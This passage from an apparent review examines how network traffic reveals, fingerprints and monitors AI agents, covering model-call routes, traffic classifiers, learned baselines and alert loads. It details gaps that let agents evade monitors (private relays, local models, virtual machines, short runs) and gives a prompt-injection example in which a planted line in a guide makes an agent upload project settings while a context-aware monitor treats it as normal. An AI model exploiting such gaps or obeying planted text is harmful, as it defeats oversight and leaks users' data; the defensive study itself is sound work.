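Model calls are the most predictable part of an agent's traffic, but they don't always go to the company that made the agent or the model. Canale and Soulis list the main routes:

| Route | Destination that the gateway sees |
|---|---|
| The model provider's own service | The provider, for example api.anthropic.com |
| A cloud company that resells the model, such as Amazon | The cloud company, under an address specific to the customer |
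| An aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models | The aggregator, whichever model replies |
| A platform such as Groq, which hosts openly available models | The platform |
| A gateway or relay that forwards model calls | The gateway or relay, possibly under an unfamiliar name |
| A model on the user's own computer, run with a program such as Ollama | Nothing |

Users of most agents can change where the agent sends its model calls by editing one setting. For *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), researchers ran Claude Code but redirected its model calls through their own gateway to a model on their own server. An observer who recognised Claude Code by its model calls to Anthropic would have missed these runs.

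Aggregators hide which company's model a user is calling. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to models from many companies, but someone watching the user's connection would see only OpenRouter's address. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) used 90 days of OpenRouter's records, which contained detailed usage data that such an observer would not see. A company gateway can also merge the model calls of many employees, much as a home router merges the traffic of many devices.

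Using a model through another provider doesn't necessarily remove all the constant traffic. When Claude Code uses a model through Amazon or Google, it stops sending telemetry to Datadog, but it still sends Anthropic the name of each site to be checked before fetching it, unless the user disables the check. The Claude Desktop app also still checks for updates from Anthropic. A connection to Anthropic may therefore mean that one of its programs is running, but it doesn't show that the program is using Anthropic's model.

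If an agent uses a local model, its outside traffic no longer includes model calls, which are otherwise the largest regular component. An agent that only edits files might then produce no outside traffic at all. If it installs a package or reads a web page, an observer sees that connection without the model calls that would normally come before and after it, and could easily mistake the traffic for that of a person or an ordinary script.

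Canale and Soulis tried to cover the known routes with a catalogue of 184 entries, each a server name, a group of names or a range of addresses. It includes 50 entries for model providers, 25 for aggregators and seven for publicly known relays. It would not include a private relay on a newly registered domain.

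## Can traffic reveal which agent or model is running?

An observer with a catalogue of providers' addresses can tell that a computer is using ChatGPT, but not which of the many agents built on ChatGPT. By October 2024, users had created 755,297 GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. People reach all of them through the same website, so an observer has to rely mainly on traffic shape to tell them apart.

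### AgentPrint

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentPrint, a system built to demonstrate a privacy risk. It identifies GPTs from the encrypted traffic between a user's browser and ChatGPT, which an eavesdropper such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record.

The GPTs' tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the eavesdropper cannot see the requests an agent makes to other services. But the tools still affect what reaches the browser. When a GPT generates an image, the browser receives a text description, then, after a pause, a large burst of data. When a GPT draws diagrams through a slow outside service, the browser receives some text, followed by a long pause. A conversation without tools produces fairly even traffic.

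AgentPrint works in three steps:

1. It divides the recording of a conversation into 1,800 time slices of equal length. If the conversation lasts three minutes, each slice covers a tenth of a second.
2. In each slice it counts packets and bytes, separately for each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers per conversation.
3. A convolutional neural network searches these numbers for patterns and outputs the name of a GPT.

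Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 7,311 conversations with 50 of the most popular GPTs. Its macro F1 scores were:

| Test | Traffic with ChatGPT only | All of the browser's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Open-world | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The additional traffic helped mainly because some GPTs link to distinctive outside websites in their replies. The test program followed these links half the time.

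Unfamiliar GPTs reduced AgentPrint's score only slightly in the open-world test, but they accounted for only about 6% of the conversations (428 conversations with 166 GPTs). The 50 GPTs that AgentPrint had learned received two-thirds of the visits to the 500 most popular GPTs, so in real use at least a third of conversations would be with GPTs it had not learned. It would probably misidentify more conversations than the test suggests.

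A second classifier sorted conversations into five broad behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to another site, and replying in plain text. Its accuracy was 94.1%, with a macro F1 of 0.924, although the paper's appendix gives 0.889. The researchers left out web browsing because it often occurred together with the other behaviours, which made the task easier. (Li and colleagues try to classify the individual steps within an agent's run, which a later section covers.)

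### Prompts that bring out the fingerprint

Zhang and colleagues designed their prompts to trigger each GPT's core function. They asked each GPT what it could do, had it write prompts for those tasks, and then refined the prompts by hand. A GPT called Diagram, for example, listed six types of diagram, and the researchers prepared prompts for all six. They discarded text-only replies under 500 characters and excluded GPTs without special tools, such as a language teacher that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.

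Leaving out off-topic prompts is reasonable because an email-writing GPT asked a casual question about health may simply answer as ChatGPT would, leaving no fingerprint to find. But real users do ask such questions. The F1 of 0.866 measures how well AgentPrint recognizes GPTs doing their specialized jobs, and it would likely be lower across everything people type into them. The researchers did make the test harder in other ways, such as giving identical prompts to GPTs with similar functions.

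AgentPrint also assumes that the eavesdropper knows when a conversation starts and that the user is talking to only one agent. Someone with several tabs open would be harder to profile.

### Identifying the model

Patterns in encrypted traffic can also help identify the model that writes the replies. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories, including summarization, coding and mathematics, and sent every prompt to every model 100 times. They then gave a random forest statistics about the times, sizes and directions of the packets, but no addresses.

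In the paper's headline results, the classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the prompt category with 76.7%, compared with 10% and 17% for random guessing. In the detailed tests on prompts it had not seen, accuracy was 95.7% and 67.4%. These lower figures are a better guide to how well an eavesdropper would do, because an eavesdropper would rarely have recorded the same prompt before.

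The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Burst features alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with only 30.2% for the total volume and direction of traffic. The sizes of the pieces in a streamed reply depend partly on how the model divides text into tokens, and the time between pieces depends partly on how fast the model runs.

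Two of the models used the same network, Qwen3-14B, but one had received further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognized them with recalls of 100% and 96.7%. It more often confused two models with different architectures. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system, including both the model and the server software.

The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that this size may depend on metadata or other records that the server adds to the reply. Even the length of the model's name could affect it. If the researchers are right, a provider could change the fingerprint by updating its server software, much as a firmware update can change a camera's traffic.

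The prompt category is harder to identify, and differences in prompt length can inflate the accuracy. The median summarization request was 1,388 bytes because it contained the text to be summarized, while the median mathematics request was 78 bytes. Requests alone gave an accuracy of 51.7%, so the researchers based the 67.4% figure only on traffic from the model to the user. The classifier most often confused coding and mathematics, where replies arrived with similar timing.

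### How well the model fingerprints hold up

Pouryousef and colleagues changed the conditions to see how much accuracy the model classifier would lose. One setting they changed was temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around each prompt | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Temperature of 0.3 | 93.2% | 75.0% |
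| Temperature of 0.5 | 93.2% | 88.8% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| 20 candidate models instead of 5 | 98.5% | 92.2% |

Identification got much worse when the prompts changed, but only slightly worse when more models were added. This is a problem for identifying the model behind an agent, because an agent's prompts change at every step. The benchmark's 60 prompts are mostly short, and repeating each one 100 times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't add to the variety of prompts.

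All of these tests were closed-world, so the classifier never had to recognize that a model was unfamiliar. Although the title refers to cloud services, the tests used small open models running on the researchers' own server. Commercial providers serve many customers on shared machines, and their response times can vary with demand. According to Zhang and colleagues, major providers also group tokens together and pad them, because earlier researchers had reconstructed parts of replies from the lengths of individual tokens.

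### Teams of agents

The same benchmark includes teams of two to five agents that work together on tasks in ten categories, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and writing research reports, with 15 tasks in each category. A central planner coordinates the team in half of the set-ups, and all agents communicate directly in the other half. The eavesdropper sees the traffic between the agents and their model but not the messages between agents.

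The abstract reports accuracies of up to 90.7% for identifying the category of task. In the detailed tests, again on unseen tasks, accuracy was 86.0% for teams with a planner and 85.3% for teams without one. The paper also gives two different totals for the number of runs, 2,838 and 3,970, so its figures may come from different versions of the dataset. Without information about packet sizes or volumes, the classifier still reached 58.7% for teams with a planner and 54.0% for teams without one, against 10% for guessing, so the order and timing of a team's model calls evidently depend on its task.

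An eavesdropper who could see only one agent's traffic still identified the task 78.0% of the time in teams with a planner and 66.5% of the time in teams without one. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on one type of team was tested on the other, so some of what it had learned was about how the team was organized.

All the agents in these teams used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the task, but it doesn't show whether a classifier would recognize the same task if the team used a different model. The researchers also captured this traffic inside the server, where there is hardly any network delay.

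The timing of traffic can depend on the network path as well as on the sender, and other software can imitate it. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) shows both problems in a router designed to give priority to agents' traffic and to check whether traffic labelled as an agent's really looks like it. With an artificial network delay added, one of the router's timing features no longer separated agents from people. The check also missed six impostors that copied the agents' traffic pattern, though it caught all 20 that looked like bulk downloads. The traffic was synthetic, based on Cisco's published averages, so these results are weak evidence of how often real agents would pass such a check.

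### Agents that visit a website

A website's operator has more evidence than a network observer because the operator can read the requests. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit a test site 30 times each with the same instructions. They compared these visits with those of people and of three conventional crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically. A simple decision tree with four features identified every type of visitor correctly. Its F1 was above 60% when it used only the first three requests.

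The agents worked at noticeably different paces: Claude was fast and consistent, while seven of ChatGPT's 30 visits lasted about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. But Kang and colleagues warn that pace may depend on the task and the website, so they looked for more stable clues in the software that sends the requests. They found the best clue in the HTTP headers, the descriptive lines that accompany a web request. In 89% of its requests, an agent called Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce.

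Encryption hides these headers from anyone between the agent and the site. Such an observer can still read the ClientHello, but in this test it did little to distinguish the agents. Four of the six agents mostly listed their ciphers in one order, and the other two used another. The order probably depended on whether the agent's computer had hardware support for a certain cipher, so moving an agent to another machine could change this part of its fingerprint.

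Classifiers also need the right categories. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a detector with only the categories "human" and "bot" classified 39.1% of real AI agents as human. With "agent" as a third category, F1 for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs. However, the detector was recognizing a side effect of the software that controlled the browser rather than how an agent reasons, and programs that aren't agents can have the same side effect.

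### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis turn this difficulty into a general argument. They divide everything an observer can learn about a program p into two parts:

- β(p) is its behaviour, which includes the programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections.
- ι(p) is its identity, which includes the name of the software and of the services it contacts.

Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same network behaviour but different identities. For example, an agent might call a model every five seconds and run a command after each call. Its twin would be the same script with the model's address replaced by a package registry's.

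Suppose an agent a and an ordinary script b show the same behaviour, so β(a) = β(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must give the same output for both, f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script. More training data would not help, because the two inputs are identical.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the logic is trivial. The practical question is how many ordinary programs closely resemble agents. A programmer's computer probably has quite a few, since installing a package, for example, involves both downloading files and running commands.

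### The twin experiment

Canale and Soulis tested their argument on a Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, and ran each one five times. Three of the workloads exactly matched agents in the test. The others were mostly programming jobs, such as installing a package with npm or building a program.

The study compared two simple behavioural rules with its own program, Agent Detector. The first rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, if it has a connection on port 443 and has started a command shell. The second applies the same test to any program. Agent Detector also looks for shells, but it first tries to establish whether the program is connected to a known model service, either by checking the address against ranges that providers publish or by finding the server's name in the computer's DNS cache, a temporary store of recent lookups. It can also find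 a model that runs on the same computer.

| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

In most of the five runs, both rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, and both missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

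Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs. The researchers had also corrected the tool and rerun the same cases after an earlier version missed four of the agents and raised a false alarm about one of the nine workloads. In the test, the tool scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting, but in normal use it scans once an hour.

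Further tests showed where it fails:

- It missed an agent that reached its model through a relay that was not in the catalogue.
- It missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and had finished before the scan.
- It missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that runs on Windows.
- It detected an agent that kept closing its connection in only 15 of 40 scans.
- It lost track of agents that kept one connection open to a provider behind a content-delivery network. The provider's name disappeared from the DNS cache within five minutes, and after that nothing linked the connection to the provider.

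All but one of these failures would also have occurred if the agent had behaved normally, because they were failures to learn an identity or to look at the right time and place.

### What richer timing might add

Canale and Soulis concede that a better behavioural detector might separate real agents from real scripts. A model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after the stream ends. A package registry doesn't send data this way. The argument about twins still holds for programs that behave identically, but a real agent and a real installation script may differ in ways the two simple rules don't cover.

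The experiment could not test how well a classifier trained on streamed replies would do. To avoid paying for model calls, the synthetic agents used invalid keys, so the model services replied with an error message instead of a stream of text. The test traffic therefore lacked the patterns that Pouryousef and colleagues used to tell models apart. The experiment does show that simple rules about shells and connections are inadequate.

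### Known agents and unknown software

The high laboratory scores don't contradict the failure of the behavioural rules, because the classifiers faced different alternatives. AgentPrint had to choose among GPTs, and Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier among ten models. Neither had to decide whether traffic came from an agent, a package manager or a video call. Zhang and colleagues let their eavesdropper find the relevant traffic by looking for ChatGPT's known addresses as the destination. Traffic shape is then needed only to narrow down a short list, much as activity patterns were for IoT devices once their services had ruled out most candidates.

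Filtering flows by destination can reduce a detector's false alarms, as an invented example shows. An office has 100,000 flows a day, of which 1,000 come from agents, and a shape-based detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. The detector would find 950 of the agents' flows and wrongly flag 1,980 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If the operator first kept only the 2,000 flows that go to known model providers, and these included all the agents' flows, the same detector would raise only 20 false alarms. In practice there would be more, because the other 1,000 flows would come from chatbots, whose traffic is more like an agent's than video call traffic is.

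A connection to a model provider shows that a program uses a model, but not that it is an agent, since a chatbot makes the same connection without running any commands. Agent Detector can check for commands because it runs on the computer. A network observer would have to infer from traffic shape, or from connections to other services, that the program was acting on the model's replies.

Traffic shape could be most useful when the destination doesn't reveal which agent or model is running, for example when an agent uses a private relay. In principle, an observer might recognize a model's streamed reply even if it came from an unfamiliar address. But a relay can change the traffic's shape by regrouping the text, and recognizing such replies among the mixed traffic of a real office was not tested in any of these experiments.

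For now, an operator who knows which agents are in use could reasonably train a classifier to tell their traffic apart. To find undeclared agents, an operator should start with traffic destinations and information from the computers themselves.

### The cost to privacy

Anyone who can record the traffic can use these methods, including people with no legitimate reason to know which agents someone uses. Using a GPT for medical diagnosis, for example, may suggest that a person is a doctor or is ill. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess 12,432 GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations each. According to the model, using the GPT would directly reveal the person's occupation in 3,184 cases, their health status in 110 and their political orientation in 25.

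The researchers also tried to infer people's occupations from the combination of GPTs they used. The correct category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people. For the real people, the researchers asked which GPTs they would use and added errors to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes, rather than intercepting their traffic.

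The 69.1% figure overstates how much the GPTs revealed. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so always naming those three categories would have been right 67% of the time. The first guess is better evidence, because it was correct for 46.3% of participants, while always guessing "manager" would have been correct for 27%. The choice of GPTs revealed something about people's work, but the study was small and the inference was often wrong.

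An employer's monitoring has a similar effect even if it doesn't involve reading messages. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly reports of active agents add up to a timeline of when each employee works with one. They designed Agent Detector to record the names of tools but no content, and to notify users when it finds an agent. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

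Padding, batching and dummy packets could make agents and models harder to identify from their traffic, though they would also add data or slow replies. They would protect users from eavesdroppers but hide the same traffic patterns from a company's own network team. Monitoring software on the company's computers would still work, since it can directly identify which program opened a connection.

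## Can an agent be given a baseline of normal traffic?

An operator who knows which agent is running may also want a baseline of its normal traffic. It is less clear what counts as normal for an agent than for a smart plug, because the plug's purpose determines nearly everything it sends, while an agent does whatever its user asks.

### Destinations, lookups, protocols and volume

The features behind IoT profiles fall into four broad groups, and agents differ from devices in each.

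A baseline of an agent's constant destinations, such as its model provider and update server, should hold about as well as a smart plug's. Destinations that depend on the task are harder to baseline. The personal assistant that Bouazizi measured contacted 28 destinations in 200 turns, and there is little reason to expect the same 28 in the next 200. The operator of a smart plug can keep recording until new destinations stop appearing, but with a general-purpose agent they may never stop. This traffic is too large to ignore, since Li and colleagues report that the model accounted for 57% of traffic when agents assessed scientific evidence and 59% when they answered general questions, which leaves about two-fifths for everything else.

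The names in an agent's DNS queries vary with its destinations. The intervals between queries depend mostly on when someone gives it work, since the coding agents in TraceLab spent most of their session time waiting for a person. Only background jobs, such as OpenClaw's daily update check, run on a timer. An alarm for missing traffic, like BehavIoT's, would suit the update check and little else, because an agent that sends nothing all weekend is probably not in use.

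The mix of protocols is probably the steadiest of the four and also the least informative. An agent usually reads documentation over an encrypted connection on port 443, and it would probably upload a stolen file the same way. Some commands, such as database queries, use other ports. An operator could reasonably flag a port that an agent has never used before, since an agent should use a new port less often than it visits a new website. But an attacker could avoid the alarm by staying on port 443.

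The dataset of agent traffic that Li and colleagues recorded gives an idea of how much volume varies. Dividing their totals by the number of runs gives these averages:

| Kind of task | Runs | Flows per run | Data per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and analysing data | 516 | 40 | 65 MB |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88 | 16 MB |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 50 | 10 MB |
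| Operating applications | 315 | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 132 | 74 MB |

The four harmless kinds of task average between 40 and 219 flows and between 10 and 65 MB. Misuse falls within this range for flows, and its average data volume is only 15% higher than coding's. An alarm set at 70 MB would separate these averages but not the individual runs, because some coding runs must have been well above 65 MB and some misuse runs well below 74 MB.

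These averages also pool five combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with three different models, Codex, and Qwen Code. Some of the differences between rows may therefore reflect which agents did more of which task, and no row is a baseline for any one agent. The direction of traffic also isn't enough to show that an agent is behaving abnormally. A large upload from a smart plug would be suspicious, but an agent's model calls can be upload-heavy during ordinary work.

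### A mixture of tasks

The underlying problem can be put in terms of probability. Let D be the destination of a connection and T the task that led to it. For a plug, the distribution P(D | plug) puts nearly all its weight on a few servers. For an agent, the distribution is a mixture over tasks:

P(D | agent) = the sum, over all tasks t, of P(t) × P(D | t)

Each task may involve only a few destinations, but the mixture is as broad as the range of things people ask for. Entropy measures this breadth in bits:

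H(D) = −the sum, over all destinations d, of P(d) × log₂ P(d)

Entropy is zero if there is only one possible destination, and it grows as more destinations become likely. It has two parts:

H(D) = H(D|T) + I(D;T)

The conditional entropy H(D|T) is an observer's average uncertainty about the destination when they know the task. The mutual information I(D;T) is the average amount by which knowing the task reduces uncertainty about the destination. Neither quantity is new to this kind of work. *Smart Anomaly Detection in Sensor Systems* (2020) lists conditional entropy among the measures researchers have proposed for detecting anomalies.

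Suppose an agent has four equally likely tasks, each with its own destination. It checks trains on a railway site, reads a software manual, books meeting rooms, or looks up salaries in a payroll service. An observer who doesn't know the task gives each destination a probability of 1/4, so H(D) = 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An observer who knows the task also knows the destination, so H(D|T) = 0 and I(D;T) = 2 bits. This second observer can flag a connection to the payroll service while the agent is supposed to be checking trains, whereas the first must always treat all four destinations as normal.

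Model calls don't change the conclusion. If half of the connections in every task go to the model provider, H(D) is still 2 bits, but H(D|T) rises to 1 bit. That 1 bit is the uncertainty about whether the next connection goes to the provider or to the task's own site, both of which are expected.

Real tasks are less predictable, because an agent may do the same task differently each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each, with simulated tools such as a calendar and a mailbox. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs of the same task. The average was 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details a model fills in when it calls a tool. Argument similarity was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clearer ones.

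When an agent fetches a web page, the address is one of these arguments, so this variation could change the destination. But many of the differences Yagubyan found were trivial, such as the format of a date, and the simulated tools had no network destinations to measure.

Li and colleagues provide a closer counterpart to the formula. They used a language model to label the steps of each run with actions, such as searching or writing code, and sorted the labels into 47 groups. They calculated how much the mix of actions varied between runs. The kind of task accounted for 35% of the variation and the specific task for another 23%. The remaining 42% was variation between runs of the same task. Each "task" is a whole set of problems, such as fixing bugs in different programs, so a monitor given the exact instruction could probably explain more than 58% of the variation. Nobody seems to have published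 the same breakdown for destinations instead of actions.

### Agents with a fixed job

The mutual information I(D;T) cannot exceed H(T), the entropy of the task. If an agent does only one task, H(T) is zero, and telling a monitor the task adds no information. A learned baseline can then be limited to the traffic that task needs. For example, an agent that enters incoming invoices into an accounting system might contact only its model provider, a mail server and the accounting service for months. Such an agent fits the conditions for IoT profiling, such as few functions and slow change, much better than a coding assistant does.

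Having one job isn't enough to give an agent a baseline. Open Deep Research, the agent in Cisco's example, only does research, but it visited 44 websites to answer one question. For an agent like this, H(T) is low and H(D|T) is high. The choice of tools therefore matters at least as much as the job description. If the invoice agent has no browser and cannot run commands, its ordinary tools limit it to a few services. If its developer adds a tool that fetches any web address, its baseline may no longer hold, even though its job is the same.

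Some researchers have tested learned baselines on fixed-job agents, though with tool calls rather than traffic. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, aim to stop prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that hijack it. They limit their method to agents with a specific use, such as an email assistant, and exclude general-purpose assistants. The method works in three steps:

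1. A classifier compares each proposed action with past legitimate runs. It considers the order of the tool calls and where each argument came from, such as the user's request, a trusted contact list or an incoming email. It allows or blocks the clear cases.
2. In unclear cases, the software allows the action if its sensitive values, such as a recipient's address, are already on an allowlist and come from a trusted source.
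3. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

On two public benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate of false alarms, someone who used an email assistant 40 times a day would be interrupted about twice. That might be acceptable where a mistake could do serious harm, but the benchmarks are not records of everyday use. *TraceAegis* (2025) also looks for departures from stable patterns of execution, and one of its test cases is an agent that triages patients for a clinic.

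A baseline of network traffic would be less precise than one of tool calls. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, which might mean that an attacker is hiding evidence. A baseline of tool calls could flag this combination, but a list of destinations could not, because both requests would normally go to the same mail server that the agent contacts on any ordinary day.

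### What may define the task

For a general-purpose agent, the formula suggests giving the monitor the task. The user's instruction is a sound basis for this because the agent is supposed to work for the user. If a developer asks for a library update, the monitor can expect connections to a documentation site and a package registry, and flag a connection to a bank. The instruction is encrypted by the time it reaches the gateway, so the monitor would have to run alongside the agent or receive the instruction from the agent.

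A network observer could instead try to infer the task from the traffic. Li and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, the best of which identified the correct scenario, out of five broad ones, 72.7% of the time. Even a monitor that always inferred the task correctly could miss a hijacking. If an attacker gave the agent a different task, the monitor might identify the new task, compare the traffic with the baseline for that task, and find nothing wrong.

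It is also tempting to give the monitor everything the agent has read. Let U be the user's instruction and W the text of the pages, emails and files that the agent reads along the way. Extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, so

H(D | U, W) ≤ H(D | U)

A monitor that also used W would therefore predict destinations at least as well, and would probably raise fewer false alarms. But an attacker may have written some of W. Suppose an upgrade guide contains a planted sentence that tells agents to upload the project's settings to check.example for a "compatibility test". A monitor that uses the guide to predict traffic will expect a connection to check.example and treat it as normal. The better the monitor is at prediction, the more reliably it will let the upload through.

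Sequeira and colleagues make a similar criticism of several existing defences, which rely on untrusted content when they form their policies. One way to limit the damage is to let such content narrow what an agent may do but never widen it. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, do this for third-party add-ons called Skills. A language model reads the Skill when it proposes limits for a task, but ordinary code rejects any proposal that exceeds what the operator has already approved. (A later section discusses policies set for each task.)

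But a monitor that uses only the instruction can't anticipate legitimate destinations that appear only in what the agent reads. For example, a guide may link to a second page, or an email may link to a form the user wants filled in. The monitor must then raise a false alarm, ask the user, or allow unfamiliar sites in general, which would defeat much of its purpose.

### Counting the alerts

Entropy measures average uncertainty, not an operator's workload. A site that an agent visits once adds almost nothing to H(D), but it still triggers an alert if the rule flags every new destination.

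Suppose an office has 200 smart plugs, 200 invoice agents and 200 coding agents, each with its own list of familiar domains. The operator receives an alert whenever one of them contacts a domain not on its list, and each alert takes five minutes to check. The numbers in this example are invented, and a month has 20 working days.

| Group | New domains for each one | Alerts per month | Time to check them |
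|---|---|---|---|
| 200 smart plugs | 1 per year | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 200 invoice agents | 1 per month | 200 | 17 hours |
| 200 coding agents | 3 per working day | 12,000 | 1,000 hours |

Handling the coding agents' alerts would take about six people working full time. If an attacker hijacked one of these agents during the month and made it contact one new server, the rule would detect it, but the real alert would be one among roughly 12,000, so recall would be perfect and precision below 0.01%. Sending the alerts to the developers instead might not help. Canale and Soulis point out that such a notice interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, and they expect users to stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts every build.

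A single shared list would reduce alerts, since many developers visit the same sites. *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, works roughly this way. It covers a list of AI programs and related package tools on Macs, and raises an alert when one of them contacts a domain that has not appeared in the past seven days, unless the domain is on a list of exceptions.

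Elastic has had to expand the list of exceptions, from 69 domain patterns in the first version, from December 2025, to 106 in the version updated in September 2026. The additions include a repository of scientific papers and flagcdn.com, which supplies pictures of flags. Elastic labels the rule's noise as medium and warns that developers who test new integrations "will naturally trigger alerts". It doesn't say how many alerts customers receive.

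Each exception also creates a blind spot. The list contains every address under amazonaws.com and github.io, where an attacker can rent storage or publish a site. The rule also covers only connections that the listed programs open themselves. Those programs include package tools such as yarn, but not curl or Python, which a coding agent can easily start.

### The practitioners' case

Companies that sell behaviour analytics, which compares accounts with their own past activity, argue that agents need their own baselines. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam says baselines made for people don't fit agents, because an agent may legitimately work at three in the morning or use dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw therefore wants to compare each agent with its own past behaviour.

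This is a good argument against judging agents by human habits, but it doesn't show that an agent's own habits are stable enough to use instead. Whitelaw says that agents' baselines will be "subject to change at any point", which is a problem because a baseline is supposed to show what has changed. Exabeam itself states that most detection models assume predictable behaviour and that agents break this assumption. Salesforce, in a post about its own logs, says that anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable.

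*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a wiki page about the practice, argues that agents are more predictable than people, because companies typically build each one for a particular deployment. This is plausible for the invoice agent but much less so for Claude Code, which thousands of developers use for unrelated work.

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* divides agents into types differently. It lists departures from a baseline as a focus for "digital workers", which act as users in their own right, but not for semi-autonomous agents such as Claude Code. A separate account helps an operator attribute activity to the right agent, but it doesn't limit what people ask the agent to do. Exabeam's examples of digital workers include OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant.

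Aviatrix, a network-security company, recommends learning how agents normally behave on the network. It places agents between people, whose traffic is unpredictable, and applications, whose traffic is more structured. It also says it is developing software to recognise MCP tools from their traffic, but it gives no measurements of how well the baselines or the software work.

Some products already monitor agents against a baseline, but they mostly use records other than network traffic. Microsoft uses sign-in activity to learn a baseline for each agent registered with its Entra identity service. It flags an agent that tries to access unfamiliar resources or signs in more often than usual. These checks do not yet run in real time.

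The only alert rate for real agents that appears to be public comes from Salesforce, whose customers build agents on its Agentforce platform. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* summarises a March 2026 conference talk by Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, who work on the platform's security. On a typical day, more than 12,000 agents are active and receive about 1.8 million prompts. The detection system produces fewer than 30 alerts that require investigation each day, or at most one for every 400 active agents.

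The system compares each session with three baselines, one for the user, one for the agent and one for the customer's organisation. It measures things like how often an agent queries a database, how much of the data it reads, and whether it opens sensitive fields it rarely uses. Requiring several signals to agree helps reduce false alarms, since a session that is unusual for the user may be ordinary for the agent.

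Thirty alerts a day is impressively few, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. The speakers recommend tuning a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts, and any detector will produce few alerts if its threshold is high enough. Salesforce was still working out how many of its alerts were correct, and the summary includes no estimate of how many attacks the system misses.

We can also learn little about network traffic from this result. Salesforce runs the platform, so it can record which user and which agent caused each database query, but a network observer would see encrypted connections and perhaps an unusual amount of data. The agents are also custom-built for particular customers, so many probably have narrower jobs than a coding assistant.

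One of Salesforce's failed experiments does apply to traffic. The team expected attackers to write complicated database queries, so it scored queries by complexity. It abandoned the score because agents write their own queries, and the complexity mostly reflected how an agent was designed. The number of new websites an agent visits could mislead an operator in the same way, since it may reflect only what the user wanted to know.

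New agents also cause extra noise for about their first 14 days, while the system learns their usual behavior. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established how long this period should be. An agent whose owner rewrites its instructions every two weeks might never complete it.

No published study appears to measure how often a learned baseline of network traffic raises alerts on agents in everyday use. There is little research on agents' outbound traffic in general. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper under network egress control, and that paper is about filtering the messages and information that agents exchange.

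The closest controlled figures come from a simulation of people and ordinary software. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) modelled a company with 200 employees and 23 software services, which together produced about 415,000 log events a day. Baselines learned over 12 hours flagged new combinations and unusual volumes. They detected 56% of attacks with 317 false alarms a day, but only 7% when limited to ten false alarms a day.

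A different set-up combined signals from several detectors, including rules tuned to ignore known harmless activity, and gave less weight to frequent signals. It detected 63% of attacks with about 11 false alarms a day. Twelve hours is a short time to learn what is normal, so longer training might have improved the baselines considerably. Still, the comparison suggests that operators should treat an unusual event as one piece of evidence rather than as an alarm by itself. This would apply even more to a coding agent, because it routinely contacts new destinations.

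## Can traffic show that an agent is doing harm?

A baseline can show only that a run is unusual. To detect harm directly, an operator could train a classifier on harmful and harmless runs, but this would work only if their traffic differs. Li and colleagues tested whether it does, using ANT, the agent traffic dataset they published in October 2026.

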